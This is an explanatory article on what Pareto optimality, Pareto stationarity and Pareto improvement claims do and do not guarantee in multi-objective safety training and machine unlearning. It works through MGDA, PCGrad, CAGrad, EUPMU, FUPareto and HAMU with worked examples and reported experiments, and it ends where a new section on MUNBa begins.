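# What Pareto Optimality Claims Guarantee in Multi-Objective Safety Training

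## What the different Pareto claims say

Multi-objective training adjusts a single AI model towards two or more goals at once. In safety work, these goals often conflict. For example, a developer may want a language model to refuse harmful requests but still help with harmless ones, or to forget how to culture a dangerous pathogen (which researchers call unlearning) but still answer ordinary biology questions. Papers on this kind of training frequently claim that the result is Pareto optimal, Pareto stationary or a Pareto improvement. These terms, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, all concern whether a model could do better on one goal without doing worse on another. The claims differ greatly in strength, and none of them is about how safe the model is.

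A loss is a number, computed from a model's outputs on some data, that falls as the outputs get closer to what the trainer wants. Unlearning uses a forget loss, which measures removal of the chosen data, and a retain loss, which measures performance on the rest. Each loss depends on the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The gradient of a loss is a list of its slopes, one per parameter, and points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A training step moves the parameters a short distance, set by the step size, in the opposite direction.

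When a model is trained on two losses, a step that lowers one may raise the other. This becomes a real risk under gradient conflict, when the angle between the two gradients is more than 90 degrees. The simplest approach is to add the losses with fixed weights and train on the total, which is called the weighted sum, or scalarization.

### Dominance, optimality and safety

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model in the set considered dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective values that the Pareto optimal models reach. A Pareto improvement is a change to a model after which the new model dominates the old one.

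Weak Pareto optimality requires only that no other model is strictly better on every objective at once. A model that refuses every request is weakly Pareto optimal because its rate of compliance with harmful requests is zero, and no other model can have a lower rate. A model that refuses only the harmful requests would still dominate it.

The meaning of a Pareto claim depends on what is "in the set considered". In the theory, the set is usually every possible setting of the parameters. In an experiment, it is the few models that the researchers trained and tested, and the undominated ones form the empirical front. A model that is optimal over all parameter settings will be on the empirical front of any test that includes it and measures the same objectives. The reverse does not hold, since a model can be on an empirical front because the other models tested were weak.

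Suppose a developer tests three models. Model A scores 95 on helpfulness and complies with 30% of harmful requests. Model B scores 85 and complies with 2%. Model C scores 80 and complies with 3%. A is Pareto optimal among the three because neither of the others is as helpful. B is Pareto optimal too. C is not, because B beats it on both measures. Yet C complies with a tenth as many harmful requests as A, so anyone who cared mainly about safety would choose C over A.

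Pareto optimality rules out sacrificing one goal for nothing in return. It doesn't limit how badly a model may do on any one goal, as long as the model does well enough on another. It also depends on which models are compared. If B were removed from the comparison, C would become Pareto optimal without any change to its answers. A model can also still do badly on one goal after a Pareto improvement. For example, a new version of A that scored 96 and complied with 29% of harmful requests would be a Pareto improvement on A.

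### Stationarity

Nobody can compare a large network with every other setting of its parameters. What an algorithm can check is the slope of each loss at the current setting, and most theorems are about that. A point (a setting of the parameters) is Pareto stationary, or Pareto critical, if some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that sum to one:

λ₁∇f₁(x) + … + λₘ∇fₘ(x) = 0, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1.

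With two losses, this happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (2025) gives an equivalent definition, that there is no direction in which every loss falls at a nonzero rate. Because the condition concerns rates, it is first-order, meaning it uses only gradients and is exact only for infinitely small steps.

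For differentiable losses without constraints, Pareto optimality implies weak Pareto optimality, which in turn implies stationarity. The second implication holds because, if some direction lowered every loss at a nonzero rate, a short enough step along it would give a model with every loss strictly lower, so the original model would not be weakly optimal. Fliege, Vaz and Vicente (2018) point out in *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* that a point need only be weakly optimal among nearby points to be stationary.

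Inferring Pareto optimality from stationarity takes an extra assumption about the losses. A loss is convex if it is bowl-shaped, so that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method* (2020) states the standard result: if every loss is convex, a stationary point is weakly Pareto optimal, and if every loss is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, a stationary point is Pareto optimal. The weak result holds because a point where a weighted average of convex losses has zero gradient is a global minimum of that average. A model that did better on every loss would have a lower average, which is impossible.

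Neural network losses are not convex. Hu and Yu (2025) remark in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization* that convexity is "rarely satisfied in deep learning". So for the models that safety researchers train, Pareto stationarity is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality.

How much slips through? According to a common gloss, no loss can improve at a stationary point unless another gets worse. That is false, and one parameter is enough to show it. Take

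f₁(x) = 3x⁴ − 8x³ + 6x² and f₂(x) = x².

The slope of f₁ is 12x(x − 1)², which is zero at x = 1. Putting all the weight on f₁ therefore meets the definition, so x = 1 is Pareto stationary. But it is not a compromise between the two losses, because moving left improves both. Both losses equal 1 at x = 1 and drop to 0.9963 and 0.81 at x = 0.9. They keep falling as x decreases to 0, where both reach their minimum of 0.

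Stationarity also doesn't distinguish a minimum of a weighted sum from a maximum. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) has an example that amounts to dividing a fixed total into three shares, with each loss equal to minus the square of one share. No division dominates any other, because raising one share means lowering another, so every division is Pareto optimal. Every division with three positive shares is also stationary, but it is a strict maximum of the weighted sum for which it is stationary. A trainer who minimised weighted sums with positive weights would never find these optimal trade-offs, which is a good reason to want a better method.

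Weighted sums also reach Pareto stationarity, so reaching it is not impressive in itself. Suppose training arrives at a point where the gradient of w₁f₁ + … + wₘfₘ is zero, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives a weighted average of the objectives' gradients that equals zero, which is the definition of Pareto stationarity.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in a convergence theorem, using the inequality that the shortest weighted average of the gradients is never longer than the gradient of the weighted sum. A point is also Pareto stationary if the gradient of just one objective is zero, since that objective can take a weight of one.

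Training on a weighted sum of the losses, if it converges, gives the same guarantee of Pareto stationarity as a specialised multi-objective method. So does training that ignores a goal altogether. For example, a model fine-tuned only on the retained data until the gradient of the retain loss is zero is Pareto stationary for forgetting and retaining, however much it still remembers of the data it was meant to forget.

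### Objectives that depend on different parameters

Even with convex losses, a Pareto stationary point may not be Pareto optimal when some parameters affect only some of the objectives. Hu and Yu give an example with three losses: f₁ = w₀² + w₁², f₂ = w₀² + w₂² and f₃ = w₀² + w₃². The only Pareto optimal point has all four parameters at zero. The point with w₀ = w₁ = 0 and w₂ = w₃ = 5 is also Pareto stationary, because the first loss and its gradient are both zero there. But the other two losses are 25 each, and setting w₂ and w₃ to zero would reduce both to zero without changing the first. The point is therefore only weakly Pareto optimal.

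Requiring a balance for each parameter separately does not guarantee optimality either. With f₁ = (w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² and f₂ = (w₁ − w₂)² + w₂², every point where w₁ = w₂ passes this test, although only (0, 0) is optimal. *A block coordinate descent method for nonconvex multiobjective optimization under Hölder continuity* (2026) proves that, for any number of parameters greater than one, some problems have an entire region of non-stationary points where block-by-block updates that worsen no objective make no progress towards stationarity.

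To define refined Pareto stationarity, Hu and Yu choose the blocks using a graph with a node for each loss and each parameter, linking every loss to the parameters it depends on. They merge the parameters in any cycle into one block and repeat until no cycles remain. A point meets the refined condition if, for every block, some weighted average of the gradients of the losses that depend on that block is zero. The weights can differ between blocks.

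Hu and Yu prove that all Pareto optimal points meet the refined condition and that all points meeting it are stationary in the ordinary sense. If each loss is strictly convex in the blocks it depends on, any point that meets the refined condition is fully Pareto optimal. In 18 of 20 trials of linear regression on California house prices, further training with the refined blocks improved on the point where the ordinary algorithm had stopped.

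The refinement is probably less useful for a language model. Two losses that share just two parameters form a cycle. When both losses depend on the whole network, everything merges into one block and the refined condition becomes the same as the ordinary one. The refinement is more useful when each objective has some parameters of its own.

### Three algorithms

Most safety training methods with Pareto claims derive from three algorithms. The oldest is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (Fliege and Svaiter, 2000) extended gradient descent to several objectives. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) presented the method under its current name, and *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) applied it to deep networks.

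At each step, MGDA solves a min-norm problem by finding the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If that average has length zero, the point is stationary and the algorithm stops. Otherwise, a small step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. For two gradients, the weight on g₁ is (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

For example, the gradients g₁ = (5, 0) and g₂ = (−2, 1) conflict. The formula puts a weight of 15/50 = 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second, so the shortest weighted average is (0.1, 0.7). A step against it lowers each loss at a rate equal to its dot product with that loss's gradient, which is 0.5 for both. The plain average is (1.5, 0.5). A step against that lowers the first loss at a rate of 7.5 but raises the second at a rate of 2.5, because the longer gradient dominates the average.

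PCGrad, introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), is the original form of gradient surgery, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another before taking the step. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each onto the plane perpendicular to the other, then combines the results. Otherwise, it leaves them unchanged. In the example, g₁ becomes (1, 2), g₂ becomes (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 1.5).

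*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad. The method searches a ball around the average gradient for the direction that makes the smallest improvement among the losses as large as possible. The ball's radius is a constant c times the average gradient's length. At c = 0, CAGrad is gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows very large it approaches MGDA.

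| Method | Direction | Rate at which loss 1 falls | Rate at which loss 2 falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.79, 0.85) | 3.96 | −0.73 |

With c = 0.5, CAGrad still raises the second loss in this example, though more slowly than the plain average does. For these two gradients, both losses fall only if c exceeds about 0.71. CAGrad with a small c therefore lacks the per-step guarantee that one small update will not worsen any objective, or will worsen it only by a set amount. MGDA has such a guarantee to first order, and so does PCGrad with two losses.

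The first-order guarantee can fail for an actual step, because the slopes change along the way. Fliege and colleagues address this with a line search, which halves the step until every loss has fallen by a sufficient amount. Without such a check, small errors can add up over thousands of steps.

A guarantee that no step worsens any training loss implies neither stationarity nor optimality, since an algorithm that never changed the model would satisfy it. But if the guarantee holds exactly at every step, the final model is at least as good as the starting model on every training loss. In some ways this is more useful to know than stationarity, because people have already tested the starting model.

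The theorems about where the algorithms end up guarantee less. MGDA's stopping points are exactly the Pareto stationary points, including bad ones. Suppose MGDA starts at x = 1.2 on the two polynomials above, with a step size of 0.1. Both slopes are positive, so the shortest weighted average is the smaller slope, that of f₁, which shrinks to zero as x nears 1. MGDA therefore approaches x = 1 but never passes it. Gradient descent on the plain sum of the two losses continues past x = 1, because f₂ still has a slope of 2 there, and settles at x = 0. This toy problem doesn't show which method works better in practice, though equal-weight sums have often been competitive in experiments.

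For PCGrad, Yu and colleagues prove that with two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. They call the second outcome potentially sub-optimal, but argue that the noise in real training makes it unlikely. Their second theorem doesn't assume convexity, but it covers only a single step. It shows that one PCGrad step gives a lower summed loss than one ordinary gradient step if the gradients conflict enough, the curvature is high and the step is large. For CAGrad, Liu and colleagues prove that with c below 1, the gradient of the average loss goes to zero. Their abstract describes this as convergence to a minimum, but for non-convex losses the theorem guarantees only a stationary point of the average loss. Such a point is also Pareto stationary, by the weighted-sum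 argument.

### How the wording drifts

Much of the confusion over these results comes from loose descriptions of sound mathematics. Désidéri correctly wrote in 2012 that MGDA converges to a "Pareto-stationary" point. The earlier research report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes a process that runs until it reaches a point "on the Pareto set", and a later application, *Meta-model-assisted MGDA for multi-objective functional optimization*, describes the method as converging to "Pareto-optimal points".

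Sener and Koltun's paper contains both versions of the claim. According to the abstract, they prove that their faster variant of MGDA "yields a Pareto optimal solution under realistic assumptions". But the theorem establishes only that, at any given step, either the current parameters are Pareto stationary or the computed direction lowers all the losses. Sener and Koltun note that a stationary point may not be optimal, and they end the theoretical part by saying that the method finds a stationary point. Later writers seem to have picked up the abstract's version. Ruchte and Grabocka (2021), in *Multi-Task Problems Are Not Multi-Objective*, describe MGDA as "guaranteeing a Pareto-optimal solution".

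Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also blur the distinction between Pareto optimality and stationarity in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*. They describe a Pareto optimal point as one where no update direction lowers all the losses at once, which is close to the definition of stationarity. However, they then say that stationarity is the more appropriate aim when losses are not convex.

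Other papers distinguish first-order conditions from Pareto optimality. *Scalable Unidirectional Pareto Optimality for Multi-Task Learning with Constraints* (2021) objects that earlier multi-task papers treated these conditions as if they ensured Pareto optimality, when they do so only in convex cases. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) says that Pareto stationarity is necessary for optimality and is "the strongest guarantee typically available" for gradient-based methods on deep networks.

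### From a theorem to a safe model

Even if a paper states its theorem correctly, concluding that a model is safe requires further steps, and the argument can fail at several of them.

Convergence proofs usually require that gradients change at a bounded rate as the parameters move. This condition typically fails for Transformers, the networks behind current language models, so *MGDA Converges Under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* proves convergence to an approximately stationary point under a weaker one. Proofs for methods that treat the objectives as parties to a Nash bargain assume that the gradients are linearly independent away from stationary points. Murthy and colleagues question how far realistic problems satisfy this assumption.

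Many proofs also require the loss to have a lower bound. If an unlearning method simply maximises the error on the forgotten data, its forget loss has no lower bound. Khosrowshahli and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the model's predictions towards those it would make on unfamiliar data. When the target is a uniform guess among C answers, the forget loss stays between 0 and log C.

The convergence guarantees are also limited. Fliege and colleagues show that, for non-convex losses, the length of MGDA's direction shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so getting ten times closer to stationarity can take a hundred times as many steps. The bound applies to the best point visited so far, but developers usually ship the last one, which may not be the best. Murthy and colleagues prove convergence only for a subsequence of the points their method visits.

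*Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) addresses another problem, which comes from training on small random batches of data. MGDA computes its weights from noisy gradients, so the average of the resulting directions differs from the true direction. A run that stops after a fixed number of steps may not be near any stationary point.

Models A and B are both Pareto optimal, so either would satisfy a theorem that guarantees convergence only to some Pareto optimal point. With MGDA and PCGrad, the point reached depends on the starting parameters and the path of training. *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that it is hard to steer multiple-gradient descent to a point with particular properties. By contrast, CAGrad is designed to reach a stationary point of the average loss, but it isn't obvious that helpfulness and safety should be weighted equally.

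The objectives are also proxies. A proxy objective is a quantity that training computes in place of the safety property people care about, such as the score from a reward model (a second network trained to predict human ratings). A model can be Pareto optimal for two reward models and still be dominated by another model on actual helpfulness and harm. Theorems about gradients cannot rule this out because they apply only to the computed scores.

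The gradients also don't cover inputs outside the training data. Users of a released model will ask questions that aren't in that data, and some will look for wording that gets past its refusals. A trade-off that is optimal on the training prompts may be poor on the prompts these users write.

Finally, a Pareto claim applies to one setting of the parameters. Developers fine-tune their models again for new tasks or compress them to run more cheaply, and other people alter models whose parameters have been released. Any of these changes moves the model away from the point the theorem described, and neither optimality nor stationarity limits how quickly safety can fall as the parameters change.

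## Unlearning with a limit on lost utility (EUPMU)

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen some of its training data. The data might be personal records that someone has asked a company to delete, copyrighted pictures, or instructions for something dangerous. The surest method is to train a new model without the data, but that is too expensive for large models. Most methods instead train the existing model a little more.

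*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which the training data is split into a forget set and a retain set, and the model is trained to lower the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The retain loss is normally the ordinary training loss on the retain set. One of several versions of the forget loss is the ordinary loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so that lowering it makes the model worse on those examples. Another is the loss for predicting random labels assigned to those examples.

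How much a model should forget depends on which data is removed. A classifier retrained without any pictures of aeroplanes never outputs "aeroplane", so it gets every aeroplane picture wrong. If researchers instead remove a random tenth of all the pictures, the retrained model still learns from many similar ones and gets most of the removed pictures right. The error rate on the removed data, or forget set, is called unlearning accuracy. Researchers usually try to match the retrained model's rate rather than maximize it.

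### A model that has forgotten nothing

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, start from a problem with using Pareto optimality as the goal. Ordinary training has already made the retain loss very low, so the pretrained model is at or near a Pareto optimum of the retain and forget losses before it has forgotten anything.

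A model is Pareto stationary if the gradient of any one loss is zero, so a pretrained model that minimises the retain loss is stationary no matter what it has memorised. If no other model minimises that loss, the pretrained model is also fully Pareto optimal, because every other model has a higher retain loss.

"Near" is often the more accurate word. Developers trained the original model on all the data, so at a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget set and the retain set cancel, but neither has to be zero. If the forget loss is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, its gradient points the same way as the retain gradient, and a short step can improve both losses. But when the model fits all its data closely, both gradients are small, so the improvement is small too.

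MGDA does badly from such a start. It moves along the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which can't be longer than the retain gradient because one possible average puts all the weight there. If the retain gradient is nearly zero, MGDA barely moves, however large the forget gradient is. Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods that treat the two losses evenly will forget too little.

The results of Khosrowshahli and colleagues give this mixed support. Their multi-objective updates stop only at Pareto stationary points. They tested two versions on a classifier that had to forget half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the target was to imitate predictions on held-out pictures, the multi-objective method got only 1.97% of the forget set wrong, against 19.54% for the retrained model. A weighted sum of the same losses did slightly better, at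 3.92%. When the target was uniform guesses, however, the multi-objective method reached 11.23% and the weighted sum only 1.59%. Pareto methods therefore don't always forget less than weighted sums, but the guarantee didn't prevent a model from forgetting almost nothing. The shortfall from the retrained model is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because Zhou and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both found that retrained models got only 8 to 9% wrong with the same network and the same share of data removed.

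### Deriving the update

Zhou and colleagues' method, Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning (EUPMU), treats the forget and retain losses unequally. Each step is designed to lower the forget loss as much as possible while letting the retain loss rise only slightly.

Write ℓᵤ for the forget loss and ℓᵣ for the retain loss, and suppose a step of size α moves the parameters from θ to θ − αd. For a short step, the forget loss falls by about α∇ℓᵤ·d and the retain loss by about α∇ℓᵣ·d. EUPMU looks for the direction d that solves

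maximise ∇ℓᵤ·d − ½‖d‖², subject to ∇ℓᵣ·d ≥ −ε.

The tolerance ε is the fastest rate at which the retain loss may rise. The term ½‖d‖² stops d from growing without limit.

To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint and maximise

∇ℓᵤ·d − ½‖d‖² + λ(ε + ∇ℓᵣ·d).

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives d = ∇ℓᵤ + λ∇ℓᵣ. The direction is therefore the gradient of a weighted sum whose weight can change at every step. Putting this d back into the expression leaves the dual problem, which has a single unknown:

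minimise ½‖∇ℓᵤ + λ∇ℓᵣ‖² + λε over λ ≥ 0.

Its derivative is zero at

λ* = (−∇ℓᵣ·∇ℓᵤ − ε) / ‖∇ℓᵣ‖².

If λ* is negative, the constraint isn't binding and EUPMU follows the unmodified forget gradient. With ε = 0, the formula removes exactly the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient. This is gradient surgery applied only to the forget gradient, whereas PCGrad applies it to both gradients.

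The two conflicting gradients from the earlier comparison of MGDA and PCGrad show what the tolerance does. Let the retain gradient be (5, 0) and the forget gradient (−2, 1).

| Tolerance ε | Weight λ | Direction d | Rate at which forget loss falls | Rate at which retain loss rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | (−1, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| 10 or more | 0 | (−2, 1) | 5 | 10 |

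If the forget gradient is instead (−2, 0), the two gradients are exactly opposite, and every direction that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss. With ε = 0, the formula gives λ = 0.4 and d = (0, 0). This is a Pareto stationary point, so unlearning stops, however much of the material to be forgotten remains in the model. With ε = 5, the direction is (−1, 0), so forgetting continues and the retain loss rises.

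With a fixed tolerance above zero, the exact update can't stop at any such compromise. When the constraint binds, ∇ℓᵣ·d equals −ε, so d can't be zero. When it doesn't bind, d is the forget gradient. The update therefore stops only where the forget gradient is zero. EUPMU is useful because it can leave Pareto stationary points while limiting the utility lost.

Computing λ* exactly requires both gradients, and so two backward passes through the network, which are the expensive part of training. EUPMU avoids the second pass by adjusting λ gradually. The slope of the dual problem is ∇ℓᵣ·d + ε, and the recent change in the retain loss gives an estimate of the first term:

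new λ = λ − β[(ℓᵣ before the step − ℓᵣ after the step)/α + ε].

Here β sets how quickly λ adjusts, and the algorithm keeps λ between 0 and a maximum D. If the retain loss has just risen faster than the tolerance allows, λ increases and the next step gives more weight to the retain loss. One backward pass on ℓᵤ + λℓᵣ then gives the update direction. In Zhou and colleagues' timings, this took about a third less time than the two-gradient version.

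The drawback is that the limit takes effect only after utility has been lost. λ starts at zero, so the first step follows the forget gradient alone, regardless of its effect on the retain loss.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3.5, on Pareto optimality, assumes that both losses are convex. It guarantees that there are non-negative weights μᵤ and μᵣ, summing to one, for which the combined loss μᵤℓᵤ + μᵣℓᵣ approaches its minimum at a rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The theorem allows μᵤ = 0, in which case a pretrained model that minimises the retain loss meets the condition before the first step.

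The theorem also has technical gaps. It assumes that the losses are bounded over the whole parameter space, but a convex function with that property must be constant. This is easy to repair, because the proof needs the bound only at the points that training visits and the minima it compares them with. The proof also bounds an average over all the steps, while the theorem is about the latest model. Zhou and colleagues say that outputting the average of the models would close this second gap, but omit the details.

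Theorem 3.7 drops convexity and so could apply to a neural network. It guarantees that

min over steps i ≤ t, and over weights μ, of ‖μᵤ∇ℓᵤ(θᵢ) + μᵣ∇ℓᵣ(θᵢ)‖

shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The smallest value over all the steps is what counts, and the first model in the sequence is the pretrained one. If its retain gradient is zero, putting all the weight on retention makes the whole expression zero at the first step. The bound then holds for ever, whatever happens afterwards. It would hold if unlearning did nothing, and equally if it ruined the model.

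Zhou and colleagues open by faulting earlier methods because a Pareto optimal model may have forgotten too little. A proof that EUPMU converges to Pareto stationarity can't rule out the same failure, so it doesn't establish their claim that the algorithm "theoretically ensures sufficient and efficient optimization even in non-convex situations".

A stronger theorem may be possible. The proof's weights come from λ, which the algorithm caps at D, so the forget loss always has at least 1/(1 + D) of the total weight. A theorem that kept this minimum would exclude a pretrained model with a large forget gradient and a retain gradient of zero. But the proof also relies on the exact λ*, which the algorithm only approximates. Theorem 3.4 shows that the approximation becomes good on average if the sum of the step sizes stays bounded however long training lasts. Theorem 3.7 assumes a constant step size,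 which makes that sum grow without limit, so the two theorems don't combine into a guarantee for one long run.

Both Pareto theorems also require β to be so small that λ barely changes late in training. The algorithm is then close to gradient descent on a fixed weighted sum, which reaches Pareto stationarity without any special method.

Two remarks in the paper are more useful than the theorems. According to Remark 3.3, the total rise in the retain loss is at most about the sum of εα over all the steps. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 and a step size of 0.001 allow a rise of about 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The rise is measured from the starting model, and the user can set the limit in advance. The limit relies on λ being accurate and on steps short enough that their errors don't add up. It also applies to a loss, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy or image quality.

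Remark 3.6 contains a stronger claim, that the forget loss approaches the lowest value any model could reach within the same limit on the retain loss. This kind of claim suits unlearning, because a model that had forgotten nothing would usually fail to meet it. But the claim builds on the convex theorem, and its derivation also assumes that the final model's retain loss is at least as high as that of the model it is compared with. This assumption would fail in the case to worry about, where training stops with the retain loss still below the limit and more left to forget.

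If the limit is tight, even the best model within it may remember too much. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory for choosing ε and must search for a good value by experiment. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) makes the limit easier to interpret by applying it to the model's retain loss instead of the rise in that loss at each step. *SAUL* (2026) objects that a limit on the retain side doesn't specify when the model has forgotten enough, and this objection applies to both designs.

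### How much EUPMU forgets

Zhou and colleagues tested the method most directly by training a ResNet-18 image classifier to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They based the forget loss on random labels throughout and changed only how they combined the two losses.

| Method | Error on forgotten class (%) | Accuracy on retained data (%) | Accuracy on test data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.68 |
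| Weighted sum | 98.44 | 96.88 | 90.97 |
| FAMO, a faster approximation of MGDA | 98.68 | 98.44 | 92.56 |
| PCGrad | 98.71 | 98.64 | 92.65 |
| One-sided surgery with both gradients | 99.53 | 99.25 | 93.70 |
| EUPMU | 99.64 | 99.69 | 94.29 |

EUPMU dominates the other four unlearning methods here, and this result supports it better than the theorems do. All the methods tied on a fourth measure, an attack meant to detect whether an example was in the training data. The gain in forgetting is small, though. PCGrad already got 98.71% of the forgotten class wrong, so this experiment is little evidence that general multi-objective methods fail at unlearning. The paper also reports the weighted sum at only one setting. Its scores match those of the random-label baseline elsewhere in the paper, for which Zhou and colleagues describe a search over learning rates but not over weights. A different fixed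 weight might have closed some of the gap.

Forgetting a random selection of pictures is a harder test, because the target error rate on the forget set is no longer 100%. Zhou and colleagues removed 10%, 30% or 50% of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100. In all six cases EUPMU made fewer errors on the forget set than the retrained model did, so it still under-forgets, which is the problem it was meant to fix. The largest relative shortfall on CIFAR-100 came with 10% removed, where EUPMU got 9.67% wrong and the retrained model 23.07%. Averaged over all four measures, however, either EUPMU or its faster variant came closest to retraining in every case.

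In the experiment most relevant to safety, Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the ability of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to produce nudity. Their forget set was 800 generated images of nude people, and their retain set was 800 of people wearing clothes. They ran 4,709 test prompts and counted the exposed body parts detected in the output. The original model's count was 608. Three earlier unlearning methods, FMN, ESD and SalUn, reduced it to 129, 108 and 13, and EUPMU reduced it to 6.

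That is a large fall, but SalUn's was nearly as large. Image quality in this experiment is shown only through example pictures, so the detection counts alone can't establish a better trade-off between forgetting and quality. Testing on a fixed list of prompts also doesn't show whether the forgetting would last under further training or deliberate attack.

A separate experiment on Stable Diffusion did measure both forgetting and image quality. Zhou and colleagues made the model forget ten kinds of object, one at a time. An image classifier found the forgotten object in none of EUPMU's images and in 0.18% of SalUn's. EUPMU also had the better average image-quality score, although SalUn scored better on two of the ten objects.

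### Other ways past the stationary point

If a method that treats the forget and retain losses equally stalls, one remedy is to prioritise one of them. Researchers disagree about which should come first. *BLUR* (2025) puts forgetting first and minimises the retain loss only among models that already minimise the forget loss. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) puts retention first and allows forgetting only where it doesn't interfere with retention. The second choice risks the same stall, because a pretrained model already retains well when unlearning starts.

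*FUPareto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between the two priorities. It deals with federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. One or more clients later ask for their influence to be removed. Early in the unlearning, the gradients conflict only mildly and MGDA can improve every loss. Later the conflict becomes severe, and the updates shrink towards zero before the unlearning is complete.

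FUPareto detects the stall with a line search. If no step size in a set range lowers every client's loss enough, the next round becomes an expansion step. The algorithm removes the part of the unlearning clients' gradients that lies in the span of the remaining clients' gradients, then moves along what is left. During expansion, the line search checks only the unlearning clients' losses, so the remaining clients' losses may rise. The following rounds return to MGDA to reverse any such increase.

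When only one client is unlearning and its gradient is exactly balanced by those of the remaining clients, FUPareto's expansion step has length zero. The unlearning gradient then lies entirely in the span of the others, so the projection removes all of it. Wang and colleagues' description of leaving the frontier obscures this limit. EUPMU halts in the same way at ε = 0. FUPareto makes progress in practice probably because its line search fails before the balance is exact. It can also move away from a pretrained model whose retain gradients are zero, since there is then nothing to project away.

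In one test, five of twenty clients asked to have their influence removed from a CIFAR-100 model. Wang and colleagues measured the remaining influence by the success rate of an attack, which was 64.1% at the start. FUGAS, an earlier method built on MGDA, reduced it only to 48.1% and left accuracy for the remaining clients at its original 39.5%, as would be expected if it had stalled at a stationary point. FUPareto reduced the attack's success rate to 1.8%, close to the 0.5% achieved by retraining, and raised accuracy to 46.0%. In a smaller CIFAR-100 test, accuracy for the remaining clients fell from 48.9% to 35.0% without the projection.

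Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, turn EUPMU's problem around. Their hardness-aware multi-objective unlearning (HAMU) fixes a minimum amount of forgetting for each step and looks for the cheapest way to achieve it. Let g be the gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set, which HAMU tries to raise, and let Δ be the change in the parameters. Each step solves

minimise ∇ℓᵣ·Δ, subject to g·Δ ≥ Q and ‖Δ‖ ≤ R,

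where Q is the required gain and R the longest step allowed. If lowering the retain loss already achieves the gain, HAMU does only that. Otherwise, it moves along g just far enough to gain Q, then spends the rest of the step length on lowering the retain loss at right angles to g.

With the gradients from the table of tolerances, g is (2, −1), the reverse of the forget gradient. For a step of length 1, a required gain of 1 leaves the retain loss unchanged, and a required gain of 2 raises it by 3. Chen and colleagues measure how hard a step is by the dot product of g and the retain gradient. This number tends to be larger when the forget and retain sets are more alike, and forgetting then raises the retain loss more.

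In theory, HAMU handles the pretrained model well. If the retain gradient is zero, the solution is a step along g, whereas MGDA would not move. The practical algorithm, however, sets R to the learning rate times the length of the retain gradient. As that length goes to zero, the required gain becomes impossible within R, and the algorithm stops. This seems to have been rare in the experiments, where Chen and colleagues usually found gradients longer than 1 on small batches.

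HAMU has another stopping rule, which applies when the required gain would raise the retain loss. In the example, it would stop the run before the step with Q = 2. As long as the linear approximation holds, T completed steps should raise the loss on the forget set by at least TQ, but a run that stops early is not guaranteed to have forgotten enough. The rule serves as a warning that further forgetting will raise the retain loss, and a user who needs the data gone would have to override it.

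Chen and colleagues switched the rule off in some experiments to test hard cases. On CIFAR-10, when they made the forget set closely resemble the retain set, only HAMU and a variant that requires a minimum gain in retention noticeably improved one loss without worsening the other. When the two sets had the same mix of pictures, HAMU still raised the loss on the forget set but worsened the retain loss.

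Chen and colleagues also tested the language model Llama-2-7B on question answering. HAMU and only one baseline improved both losses, and HAMU improved them more. But the retention-first variant ended with a slightly worse retain loss than it started with, even though every step was supposed to improve it. They attribute this to steps too large for the linear approximation, and lowering the learning rate fixed it.

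## Unlearning by bargaining between two gradients (MUNBa)

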